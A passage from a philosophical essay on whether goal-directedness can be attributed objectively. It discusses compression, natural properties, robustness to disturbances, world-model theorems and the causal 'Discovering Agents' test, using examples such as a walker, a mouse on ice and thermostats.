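| Follows the observed policy, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the policy prescribes, 0 for others | Wants to do exactly what they do |
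| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the policy prescribes, 0 for others | Dislikes everything they do and always chooses it |

The pair in the top row is a device description with an unused goal attached, and the pair below it uses a version of the fitted utility function.

The three degenerate pairs are also about as short as any compatible pair could be. Suppose the shortest program for the policy takes 10,000 bits. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" to any compatible pair gives a program for the policy, so if that instruction takes 20 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 9,980 bits. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few simple instructions. If these instructions take at most 50 bits, each pair is at most 10,050 bits long, which is within 70 bits of the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone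 could invent a language in which these instructions were very long, so they claim the result only for "reasonable" languages.

The counting argument for goals that save many bits is still correct, but it applies only if the observer chooses the planner before seeing the behaviour. That is easy when the observed agent is a walker that never errs, and hard when it is a human.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they call this part of their case a conjecture, that the intended pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and weaknesses, is longer than the degenerate pairs. It has to include the strength of each bias, such as how much irrelevant numbers like the last digits of a social security number affect what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. The intended pair also depends on who is judging, since Americans and Indians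 explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

This part of the argument is weaker, because the intended pair may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, if human behaviour comes from something like a planner working on something like a reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that same program. But the difference might be so few bits that a change of language could reverse the result.

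Their other result does not depend on this conjecture. If we reverse both halves of the intended pair, we describe a person who wants the opposite of what we thought and is bad at getting it in exactly the opposite way. The two reversals cancel out, so the policy stays the same. The two descriptions differ in length by at most the few bits needed to say "reverse both". Preferring shorter descriptions is therefore not a reliable way to distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

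Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. He probably doesn't, but he has been betting confidently. Alice matches his bet, which ends the hand. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Both explanations fit the bet, but they give her opposite goals.

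If Alice were a computer program, an observer could look inside it to see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate his chances. But the observer would have to trust that a variable labelled as Bob's behaviour represented that behaviour. Penalising computing time does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that efficient versions of the degenerate pairs take hardly longer to run than the policy itself.

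### Natural properties

A defender of the compression reply could say that one language is better than the others because its basic words stand for real divisions in the world. David Lewis gave the best-known account of such divisions in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that a few properties are perfectly natural, probably those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Things that share them really resemble one another. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply one can define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

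Lewis needed this distinction for a problem much like the one about language B. On his account, the laws of nature belong to the system of truths with the best balance of simplicity and strength. But someone could invent a predicate F that applies to things only in worlds where some complicated theory is true. The theory could then be stated as "everything is F", which is as simple as a theory can be. Lewis ruled this out by requiring the basic words of the language to stand for perfectly natural properties.

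Lewis applied the idea to desires as well. Behaviour that fits a desire for long life may fit equally well a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis thought that a correct interpretation favours the more natural desire, other things being equal.

This would exclude the special command in language B, but it would not settle the close cases. Two programming languages can have the same natural vocabulary but different grammars, and so give different description lengths. Attempts within computer science to identify one language as the natural choice have not succeeded. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Markus Müller made a remarkable but unsuccessful attempt to identify natural universal machines from how likely each is to simulate the others. Another proposal is to accept only languages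 with a short interpreter on some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

"Balloon", "checkmate" and "warm room" would also have extremely long definitions in terms of mass and charge. This need not favour devices, since describing a device that responds to balloons also requires the word "balloon", but it makes the comparison impossible in practice. Lewis's proposal also doesn't help with reversed pairs, because wanting Bob to lose is about as natural as wanting him to win.

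### Observers with similar limits

A more modest reply is that real observers never use languages such as B. They all have finite memory and limited time, and they choose their language before they encounter the system.

Fixing the language in advance is a strong restriction because short descriptions are scarce, which is also why few goals have them. A language can give names shorter than 10 bits to at most 1,023 objects, and a designer who has not seen a system is very unlikely to have given one of those names to its device description.

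Differences in computing power also matter less than the Martian example suggests. If the penalty is the logarithm of the time a calculation takes, a computer that is a thousand times faster reduces it by only about 10 bits, and one that is a million times faster by about 20. Real observers should therefore agree about a chess champion. None of them could store a table with a reply for every position, whatever language they wrote it in. They may well disagree about a thermostat, because its two descriptions are about equally long.

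This makes agency something all actual observers would agree on in clear cases, which is less than Lewis was trying to secure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that any principle for picking out meaningful goals, including a preference for simple ones, is an arbitrary choice by the observer. "Arbitrary" is about right for the thermostat but too strong for the chess champion, since people would reach the same answer about the champion in any language they are likely to use.

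### Green and grue

One could also accept that simplicity depends on language and deny that this is a problem for agency in particular. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so our observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The first predicts that an emerald dug up after that date will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

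"Green" looks simpler than "grue" only to people who already use "green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which reverses the two colours, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". So everyone who learns from experience relies on a language in which some hypotheses are simpler than others. According to the reply, if this does not make the colour of emeralds depend on the observer, it should not make agency depend on the observer either.

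The reply succeeds for hypotheses that make different predictions. After the date, the speaker of "grue" will dig up green emeralds and have to revise the hypothesis. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* generalises this point: when an ideal predictor that favours short programs learns a sequence produced by a fixed computable rule, its number of mistakes cannot exceed the complexity of the sequence, so a change of language changes this limit only by a constant. An observer choosing between "it turns right at walls" and "it wants the blue balloon" is in the same position as someone choosing between green and grue, because the two descriptions will eventually lead to different predictions and the observer can then see which was right.

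But describing a system as an agent always gives the same predictions as describing it as a device that contains the same planner and goal. Reversing Alice's goal also leaves the predictions unchanged if her planner is reversed too. In these cases, future behavior will never rule out one description and not the other.

Physics also has pairs of this kind. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a hypothetical theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle along exactly the path that general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over the angels. But someone who only wants predictions can use either theory, so it hardly matters which one a language makes simpler.

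The choice of which goal to ascribe matters when somebody intends to act on it. Suppose a man drinks a great deal of coffee. On one description, he wants the coffee. On another, he would rather drink less but cannot break the habit. With suitable planners, both descriptions predict that he will drink the same amount at the same times. A machine built to give him what he wants would bring him more coffee if it used the first description and help him cut down if it used the second.

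## Does reaching an end despite disturbances show a goal?

An observer who wonders whether a man really wants coffee can hide the jar and see what he does. He may search the cupboards and then walk to the shop, or he may make tea instead. According to the *robustness reply*, a system really has a goal only if it still reaches that goal when something disturbs it.

Disturbances will not settle every question of this kind. A man who cannot break his coffee habit may search for the jar just as hard as one who loves coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs of planner and reward function also predict the same behavior as each other, whether or not the jar is there. But few observers know a system's whole policy. Most have seen only a trajectory or two, so a disturbance can show them what the system does after a history they have never seen.

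### Plasticity and persistence

In the mid-twentieth century, several writers tried to define purpose in terms of robustness, without mentioning minds. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff based his account on what he called *directive correlation*. A gun tracking an aeroplane is an example. The plane's course at one moment affects both where the gun points and where the plane is a little later. If the plane had come in further north, the gun would have pointed further north too, and the shell would still have hit.

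Sommerhoff's definition has three parts. Some earlier event affects both the system's response and its circumstances. If that event had been different, within some range, the response and the circumstances would both have differed but would still have matched. Only matching pairs of response and circumstances lead to the goal. A gun that has rusted in place and hits a plane by luck does not meet this definition, because its aim would have been the same whatever course the plane took.

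The philosopher Richard Braithwaite used a similar idea, *plasticity*, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* takes the concept from a text Braithwaite published in 1947. Behaviour is plastic if it would reach the same end in a range of circumstances, often through different chains of causes. The wider the range, the more plastic the behaviour. An observer who records only the end can easily miss plasticity. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* gives the example of an automatic device that counts how often a laboratory animal presses a lever. The count doesn't show how the animal got to the lever, or that it used different paws at different times.

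Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, added *persistence* in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to the subject in two lectures in 1977. As Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel called behaviour plastic if the system can reach its goal by alternative paths or from different starting points. He called it persistent if the system adjusts to changes that could keep it from the goal. A standard example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the level rises or falls, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it, until the level returns to normal.

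Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel used persistence to exclude the knee-jerk reflex from goal-directed behavior. An inner program controls the kick, but the reflex doesn't produce a different movement if somebody holds the leg down.

### A crate in the way

Suppose a room has three rows of five cells, with a walker at the left end of the middle row and a door at the right end of that row. The walker moves right four times, reaches the door and stops. This trajectory fits both the goal "reach the door" and the goal "trace exactly this path".

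On the next run, somebody drops a crate into the middle cell of the room just after the walker's first step. The shortest way to the door now takes five moves: up, right, right, down and right, or the mirror image through the bottom row. "Reach the door" therefore predicts that the walker will leave the middle row at once.

The other goal, "trace this path", predicts nothing after the crate lands if only the exact path counts, because every move is then equally bad. Suppose instead that the walker gets one point for each move that ends in the middle row. Going round the crate scores 2, because three of the five moves end in another row, while pushing against the crate five times scores 5. The goal then predicts that the walker will stay where it is and push.

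If the walker goes around by the top row, its path refutes this version of the tracing goal. But the observer can write another, such as "keep to the middle row, unless a crate lands in the middle cell after one step, then go up, right, right, down and right." This fits both runs. If a second crate forces the walker through the bottom row, the observer can add another clause. The same method works for any series of disturbances, and the fitted utility function covers every possible series in advance.

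So robustness can answer the triviality charge only if goals are also limited, though the limit can be quite loose. If a goal has to be a cell where the walker ends up, there are only fifteen candidates, and the two runs rule out all but the door. Another option is to limit the length of goals. Naming one of fifteen cells takes four bits, however many crates fall, while listing twenty detours of five moves each takes 200 bits, at two bits a move. The counting argument proved that few policies have a short goal, so each detour that a short goal predicts is further evidence for it. A third option is to make observers state the goal before the crate falls, since a goal tailored to the first two runs does not usefully predict the next one.

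### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) extended the idea to physical systems in general. An *optimizing system* tends to move into a small set of configurations, its *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. For example, a building site with its builders and bricks is an optimizing system whose target set contains the configurations with a finished house. If somebody knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day.

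Flint also describes a short computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts from an estimate *x* and minimises (*x*² − 2)² by subtracting 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2) from *x* at each step. An estimate of 1 becomes 1.004, then keeps rising slowly. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the estimates fall slowly. Either way, they settle at about 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed their data like this while they were running.

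Billiard balls do not form an optimizing system, because if someone nudges one while they are rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement. A capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system either. The cap keeps the water in, but a molecule placed outside does not go back. Dennett's lectern fails for the same reason. If it wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world, it should return after someone pushed it across the room, but it does not.

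However, a tree qualifies as an optimizing system, since it will grow back to full size after losing its branches or even its trunk. Flint does not regard it as a goal-directed agent, and he treats optimizing systems as a wider class than agents. He also warns against asking which part of such a system does the optimizing. A person trying to get rich needs a working liver, but it would be absurd to say that the liver is trying to get rich. Calling something an agent does pick out a part, such as the walker rather than the room, so whoever does this has to draw a boundary that Flint's definition leaves out.

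### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is plastic, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and persistent, because it rolls back if someone flicks it. A ball in a valley is likewise an optimizing system by Flint's definition. Yet hardly anyone would say that a marble has a goal. Bedau quotes Nagel's admission that without some further condition "well nigh all processes" would be goal-directed, which would make the concept superfluous. This is a weaker form of the triviality charge, since the billiard balls and the lectern still fail the test of reaching an end despite disturbances.

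Nagel also required the variables controlling the system to be *independent*, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. In a shallow bowl, the pull towards the centre is proportional to the marble's distance from it, so nobody can vary one without the other. By contrast, no law of nature connects the amount of water in the blood with the rate at which the kidneys work. They vary together only because of how the animal's body is built.

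The condition seems to correctly separate systems that have goals from those that don't, but Bedau tried five ways of specifying which variables have to be independent and found none satisfactory.

| Requirement | Case that it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
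| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Most genuine goal-directed systems fail, because they balance the two |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, because the balance disappears if someone smashes the bowl |

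Nagel adopted the last version in reply to criticism. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of weighted arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. But if disconnecting the governor shows that its variables are independent, then smashing the bowl shows the same about the marble. A defender would have to explain why the bowl is a mere background condition and the governor's linkage is not.

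Nagel's condition also depends on the observer, because it concerns variables that no *known* law connects. An observer who knew a law connecting every pair of variables would find no goal-directed systems. Suppes reports that Nagel accepted this relativity as an honest admission of the state of science. Nagel had pointed out in 1961 that people thought falling bodies were seeking their natural places until they understood the physics. He left it open whether the same system could often be "classified in alternative ways depending on the perspective from which it is viewed".

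*Redirectability*, which Flint calls retargetability, is a better answer. A system has it if a microscopic change would make the system pursue a different target just as robustly. Suppose a robot in the valley makes sure that the ball reaches the bottom. The robot will lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it rolling, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. If somebody changes the sign of one calculation in the robot's memory, the robot will get the ball to the top just as reliably. No comparable change would make an unaided ball go to the top. Flint suggests that changes like this "may point to a concept with some similarity to that of an agent".

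This test also separates the marble from the thermostat, since a small turn of the dial gives the thermostat a new target temperature. An engineer who understands the mechanism gets the same result as a householder who doesn't. But redirectability is a matter of degree, and a designer can easily add it to a system. A marble in a bowl mounted on a motor, with a dial that controls the tilt, has as many targets as the dial has settings. The test can also exclude too much. To redirect a tree's growth, someone would have to alter the genes in all its cells at once. An animal whose desires were spread through its body in the same way would be very hard to redirect, but that would hardly show that it had no desires.

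One could instead accept the marble as a very weak case. *Defining optimization* calls such systems "boring optimization" and observes that people are interested in optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. But what surprises people depends on what they already know.

### Who picks the target and the disturbances?

In all these examples, the observer chose what counted as the target and what counted as a disturbance. For the walker, the target was the door and the disturbances were crates. Another observer might have turned out the lights instead and found that the walker ended up in a corner. A critic can say that the first observer found a goal and the second didn't because they chose different tests.

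*Defining optimization* raises the most extreme version of the worry about targets, that any exact outcome could count as what the system was optimizing for. Disturbances deal with this fairly well. Suppose an observer says that the billiard balls were aiming for precisely the arrangement in which they came to rest. One nudge refutes this, because the balls then stop in a different arrangement. The observer could nudge the balls twenty times and put all twenty-one final arrangements into the target set, which would still be tiny compared with all possible arrangements, but the twenty-second run would almost certainly end outside it. To cover future runs, the observer would have to include nearly every arrangement. A set that large clearly fails Flint's requirement that the target set be small compared with the basin, though other cases will be borderline because Flint gives no exact threshold.

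The observer chooses which disturbances to ask about, but the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. The walker reaches the door when crates block its path but not in the dark, and the two observers can agree on both facts. A Martian would agree too, because the test depends on where the walker ends up, not on how well anyone could have predicted it. In this respect, robustness is less open to the relativity charge than Dennett's requirement of added predictive power.

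Once someone has stated the target, the basin and the disturbances, anyone can check the claim and may find it wrong. For example, the square-root program fails from some starting numbers, although Flint says it reaches its target from any number the computer can represent. From −1 it settles at −1.41421, and at 0 it stops immediately because the slope there is zero. From 100, the next estimate is about −3,899, and later ones swing further and further away. The program does succeed from every number between 0.1 and 15, so it is still a good example of an optimizing system, but with a smaller basin than Flint thought.

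The observer's interest doesn't make a system goal-directed. Bedau points out that if it did, there would have been no goal-directed systems before there were people, undiscovered organisms would have no goals, and a marble would acquire a goal as soon as somebody cared whether it reached the bottom of the bowl. None of this follows if interest only determines which target someone tests. But critics can still ask which targets a system has to reach, and despite which disturbances, to count as an agent, and the test results don't settle that.

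### Recovering the world from the agent

A reviewer of Flint's essay thought it left out an agent's essential ability to steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. A bacterium spreading through a population and a climate warming out of control both move towards a target, but in the reviewer's view an agent needs this versatility too. Two theorems describe what it requires.

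In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that when an agent does well after many changes to its environment, an observer can work out from its choices how that environment works. For example, suppose an agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether a lamp is lit. The lamp is normally lit with probability *p*, which the observer doesn't know. The observer announces that with probability *q* they will force the lamp off, so the chance that it is lit is (1 − *q*)*p*. An agent that always makes the best guess will switch from "lit" to "unlit" when this falls below 1/2. If it switches when *q* is 3/8, then *p* must be 1/2 ÷ 5/8, or 0.8.

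By forcing a wall switch on or off as well, the observer can learn how the lamp depends on the switch. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all tasks of the kind they consider, an observer can work out from the agent's choices a complete causal model of everything that affects its score, that is, which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If the agent's average score can fall slightly short of the best possible, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out nearly optimal choices after changes such as forcing the switch.

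These results need strong assumptions. The agent must do well after every local change to any variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such changes, though it may be told what has changed. The best choice must depend on the state of the environment, and the observer must know the agent's utility function. The agent's choice must also not affect the environment, just as guessing does not affect the lamp. This rules out most of what walkers and animals do. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title claims the result "even under mediation", meaning for choices that do affect the environment.

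Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, let the agent act on its environment and varied its goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see them all and get from any one to any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state never change. The agent is given a goal, such as visiting several states in a particular order, and never chooses at random. For every goal with up to *n* stages, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

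Suppose an action leads from one state to another with probability *P*. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate *P* from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 1/2 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals with 101 stages and 0.0075 for goals with 10,001. For goals with two stages, the limit is 0.75, which is too large to be useful.

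The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose a step on an icy cell succeeds with probability 0.7. The observer asks the agent to attempt the step 100 times and to succeed either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The agent must show which goal it has chosen by its first move. A perfect agent will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 69 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 70, so the observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7.

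Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But the theorem does not extend to agents that are good only at goals they must achieve in the next step, and an observer can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from those agents' policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), according to its title, extends the result to environments that the agent can see only in part.

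"World model" is a loose term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and some people apply it to any policy. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in Conant and Ashby's older "good regulator theorem" (1970) could be a policy of doing the same thing in every state, a standard the lectern would meet. Yet people often cite that theorem as proof that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it. The newer theorems require that an observer can recover the actual probabilities from the policy. They do not show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in the ordinary sense.

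Even so, these results limit one of the freedoms behind the triviality charge, the observer's freedom to choose which beliefs to ascribe. McGregor and colleagues allowed an observer to ascribe any beliefs that made a policy optimal, including beliefs about a world quite unlike the real one. If an agent is competent at enough goals, however, a fixed procedure recovers a world model from its policy, and that model must be approximately true. Richens and colleagues add that if the agent is competent only by the standards of its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. A lectern could not meet the competence requirement, since it would have to reach whichever state was set as its goal.

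But the observer has to know the goal before using the procedure. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning works out a policy from a goal and an environment, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and an environment, and their method works out an environment from a policy and a goal. Someone who watches a fox cross a field has not given it a goal and may not know what it believes about the field. So they can explain a detour by supposing that the fox wants to avoid a hedge, or that it wants to reach the hedge but is mistaken about where it is.

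## Can experiments on causes and effects identify agents?

Besides putting obstacles in the fox's way, someone who wants to explain its detour can change what its movements lead to, give it time to learn the new effects, and see whether it starts to behave differently. According to the *causal reply*, a system is an agent only if its policy would change when the effects of its actions changed.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave this definition a mathematical form and worked out which experiments would test it. They started from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent to act. A firm sets the price it expects to be most profitable, so it would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also stops the water very well, but if somebody widened the pipe, the rock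 would stay the same size and the water would get past. By this definition, the firm is an agent and the rock isn't.

### Variables, arrows and mechanisms

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, changes the second or its probabilities. For example, rain makes a lawn wet, so an arrow runs from the rain to the wetness. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. Someone who turns a hose on the lawn intervenes on its wetness, and this has no effect on the rain.

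Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. Air temperature depends on altitude, for instance, and the mechanism variable for temperature is the rule that connects them. Mechanisms of this kind usually don't depend on one another. Some countries have more mountains than others, but the rule connecting temperature with altitude is the same in all of them.

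Agents are an exception. The mechanism variable for a firm's price is its pricing rule, which depends on another mechanism, how customers respond to prices. Since prices affect sales, the arrow from the customers' mechanism to the firm's runs against the ordinary direction of cause and effect, and the experiments are designed to detect arrows like this.

### The mouse on ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It sets off to the left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and on the left otherwise.

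The graph has three ordinary variables. The mouse's choice affects its final position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. The three mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness *p* and the cheese's location *q*.

If *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.9, a mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The first product covers the trials in which the mouse doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, and the second covers those in which it slips left and finds the cheese there. A mouse that sets off to the left gets the cheese with probability 0.30. Changing either *p* or *q* can reverse this.

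| *p* | *q* | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the bottom row, the cheese is usually on the left, but the ice is so slippery that the best way to reach the cheese is to set off to the right.

A mouse switches sides if it learns that the experimenter has changed *q* from 0.9 to 0.1. To let the mouse learn this, the experimenter keeps the new setting for many trials and records what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled. If the experimenter instead moved the cheese in a single trial, the mouse would set off in its usual direction, because it cannot see where the cheese is and would have no chance to adapt.

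### From experiments to a graph

An experimenter who doesn't know which variables are decisions or goals can find out in three steps. The first is to draw the arrows. The experimenter picks two variables and holds all the others fixed, including any other mechanisms, then draws an arrow from one to the other if changing the first changes the second. In the mouse's case, this produces arrows from the ice and the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule.

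The next step is to separate what the mouse cares about for its own sake from what it cares about only as a means. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two mechanisms *terminal* if it passes two tests.

1. The decision rule still responds to the variable's mechanism after somebody has cut off that variable's effects on everything else.
2. The decision rule stops responding once somebody has cut off the effects of the decision itself.

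The arrow from the ice fails the first test. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, so the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice. The arrow from the cheese passes, because getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph to cut off. It also passes the second test. If the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square whichever way it sets off, a mouse that has learned this has no reason to switch sides when the cheese moves.

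In the third step, the experimenter labels the graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. So the mouse's direction is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither.

The second test seems to exclude the marble in the bowl, which caused trouble for the robustness reply. The marble's motion does respond to the shape of the surface, since it rolls away from the centre if somebody bends the bowl into a dome. But suppose a hand catches the marble as soon as it moves and always puts it in the same place. The marble still starts to roll downhill every time, even though its rolling no longer affects where it ends up.

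Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds exactly the right decisions and utilities under certain assumptions. Every agent must choose the best rule for every setting and never switch between equally good rules without a reason. The experimenter must be able to impose any fixed relation between a variable and its causes, in a way the agent can learn about. Kenton and colleagues also assume that only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them. This last assumption rules out in advance anything that would pass the two tests without being an agent. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure correctly labels ideal agents, but it leaves open whether everything that passes the tests is an agent.

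Few real systems would allow all these experiments. Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt commented on the Alignment Forum that the work's main value lay in clarifying concepts, and that it was "almost irrelevant" whether anyone had practical algorithms for carrying it out.

### The rock and the compression reply

Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of Orseau, McGill and Legg's test, which compares the lengths of agent and device descriptions. One is that the test cannot work when a system has very few possible behaviours. The mouse on ice sees nothing before it moves, so it can follow only two fixed rules, "go right" and "go left". One bit specifies which it follows, and no goal could shorten that description by much.

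This is correct for a mouse in one setting, but the causal experiments produce more behaviour to describe. If the experimenter tries a hundred settings of *p* and *q*, listing the mouse's choices takes a hundred bits, while "it wants the cheese" predicts all of them. A defender of compression could apply the compression test to this longer record and get the answer Kenton and colleagues want.

The other criticism is that the compression test depends only on what a system actually does, so, according to Kenton and colleagues, it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent that wants to keep the water back. The rock is probably not the best example because, like the lectern, it has a very short device description, which a goal is unlikely to improve on. The difference between the two tests is clearer for a system whose behaviour is complicated and serves a goal well but never adapts. For example,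 the compression test counts AlphaGo's trained network as an agent, but the causal test doesn't.

### Thermostats and trained programs

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder, so the heater stays on. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent, because its policy doesn't change when the effects of its actions change. The thermostat did count as an agent under the redirectability test, because turning the dial gives it a new target.

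But if the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have designed it differently. So the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent by this definition. The same is true of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is fixed once training ends, so it won't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. But training it again under the new conditions would produce a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent, while the finished policy generally isn't.

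Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. The question hardly arises for people, because anyone can tell a person that an action now has different effects, and the person will usually act differently.

Oddly, a lectern and its carpenter would together be an agent under this definition, since the carpenter would have made the lectern taller for a taller speaker. So would a rock and the person who cut it to fit a pipe. The definition is still not trivial, because something in each combined system does adapt. A stone that has rolled down a hill would not qualify, since it has no maker who would have made it differently.

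It is harder to explain why the mouse counts as an agent by itself when a trained program doesn't. Both need many trials to adapt, and the trials change the mouse's brain just as they change the program's stored numbers. But the mouse's learning process is inside the mouse, while the program's is in the laboratory's training equipment. An observer who considers only the program will therefore give a different answer about whether the system is an agent from one who includes the equipment. They can still agree on what would happen if the program's actions had different effects, with or without retraining.

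### Three graphs of a thermometer

The experiments begin with a list of variables that somebody has chosen. The abstract of the journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), says that the procedure finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the effect of the choice of variables with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what the finished thermometer is like, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. Three modellers include different variables and get different answers about what is an agent.

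| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people began to measure temperature on another scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. The first modeller sees this change in the blueprint's mechanism. The second has left out the blueprint and sees only that a different thermometer results, so the thermometer looks like the decision. The third has left out the readings, so it looks as if the designer wanted a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake. In general, when a modeller leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions instead. When a modeller leaves out a utility, the procedure labels the variables that directly affect that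 utility as utilities instead.

Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame, meaning the choice of variables, but they reply that the three graphs don't contradict each other. In the first graph, the thermometer's mechanism is the way the blueprint determines the thermometer. In the second, which has no blueprint, the same name refers to how likely each kind of thermometer is. Each answer is also reasonable in its own context, since people say both that a designer decided on a blueprint and that a company decided to produce a certain thermometer.

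They also advise modellers to choose variables that they know how to measure and intervene on. The values of a variable should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. These rules exclude many bad choices, including variables that someone could define only by already knowing the answer they wanted. But the first piece of advice is to include the parts of the world "that we are concerned with", and different people are concerned with different things. The relativity charge therefore still has some force against the labels, though much less against the experimental results, because a Martian who ran the same experiments on the same variables would draw the same graph.

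### Who labels the mechanisms?

The modeller has to choose the variables and also say which of them are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the definition doesn't determine which ones are. The criticism carries some weight because two of them, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, had also worked on *Discovering Agents*.

In their example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. A modeller can draw this as an ordinary causal graph, with arrows from the cheese's position to the mouse's movement and from both to whether the mouse gets the cheese. The procedure finds no agent in this graph because no variable is marked as a mechanism. If the modeller redraws essentially the same causal model with some variables marked as mechanisms, the procedure finds an agent.

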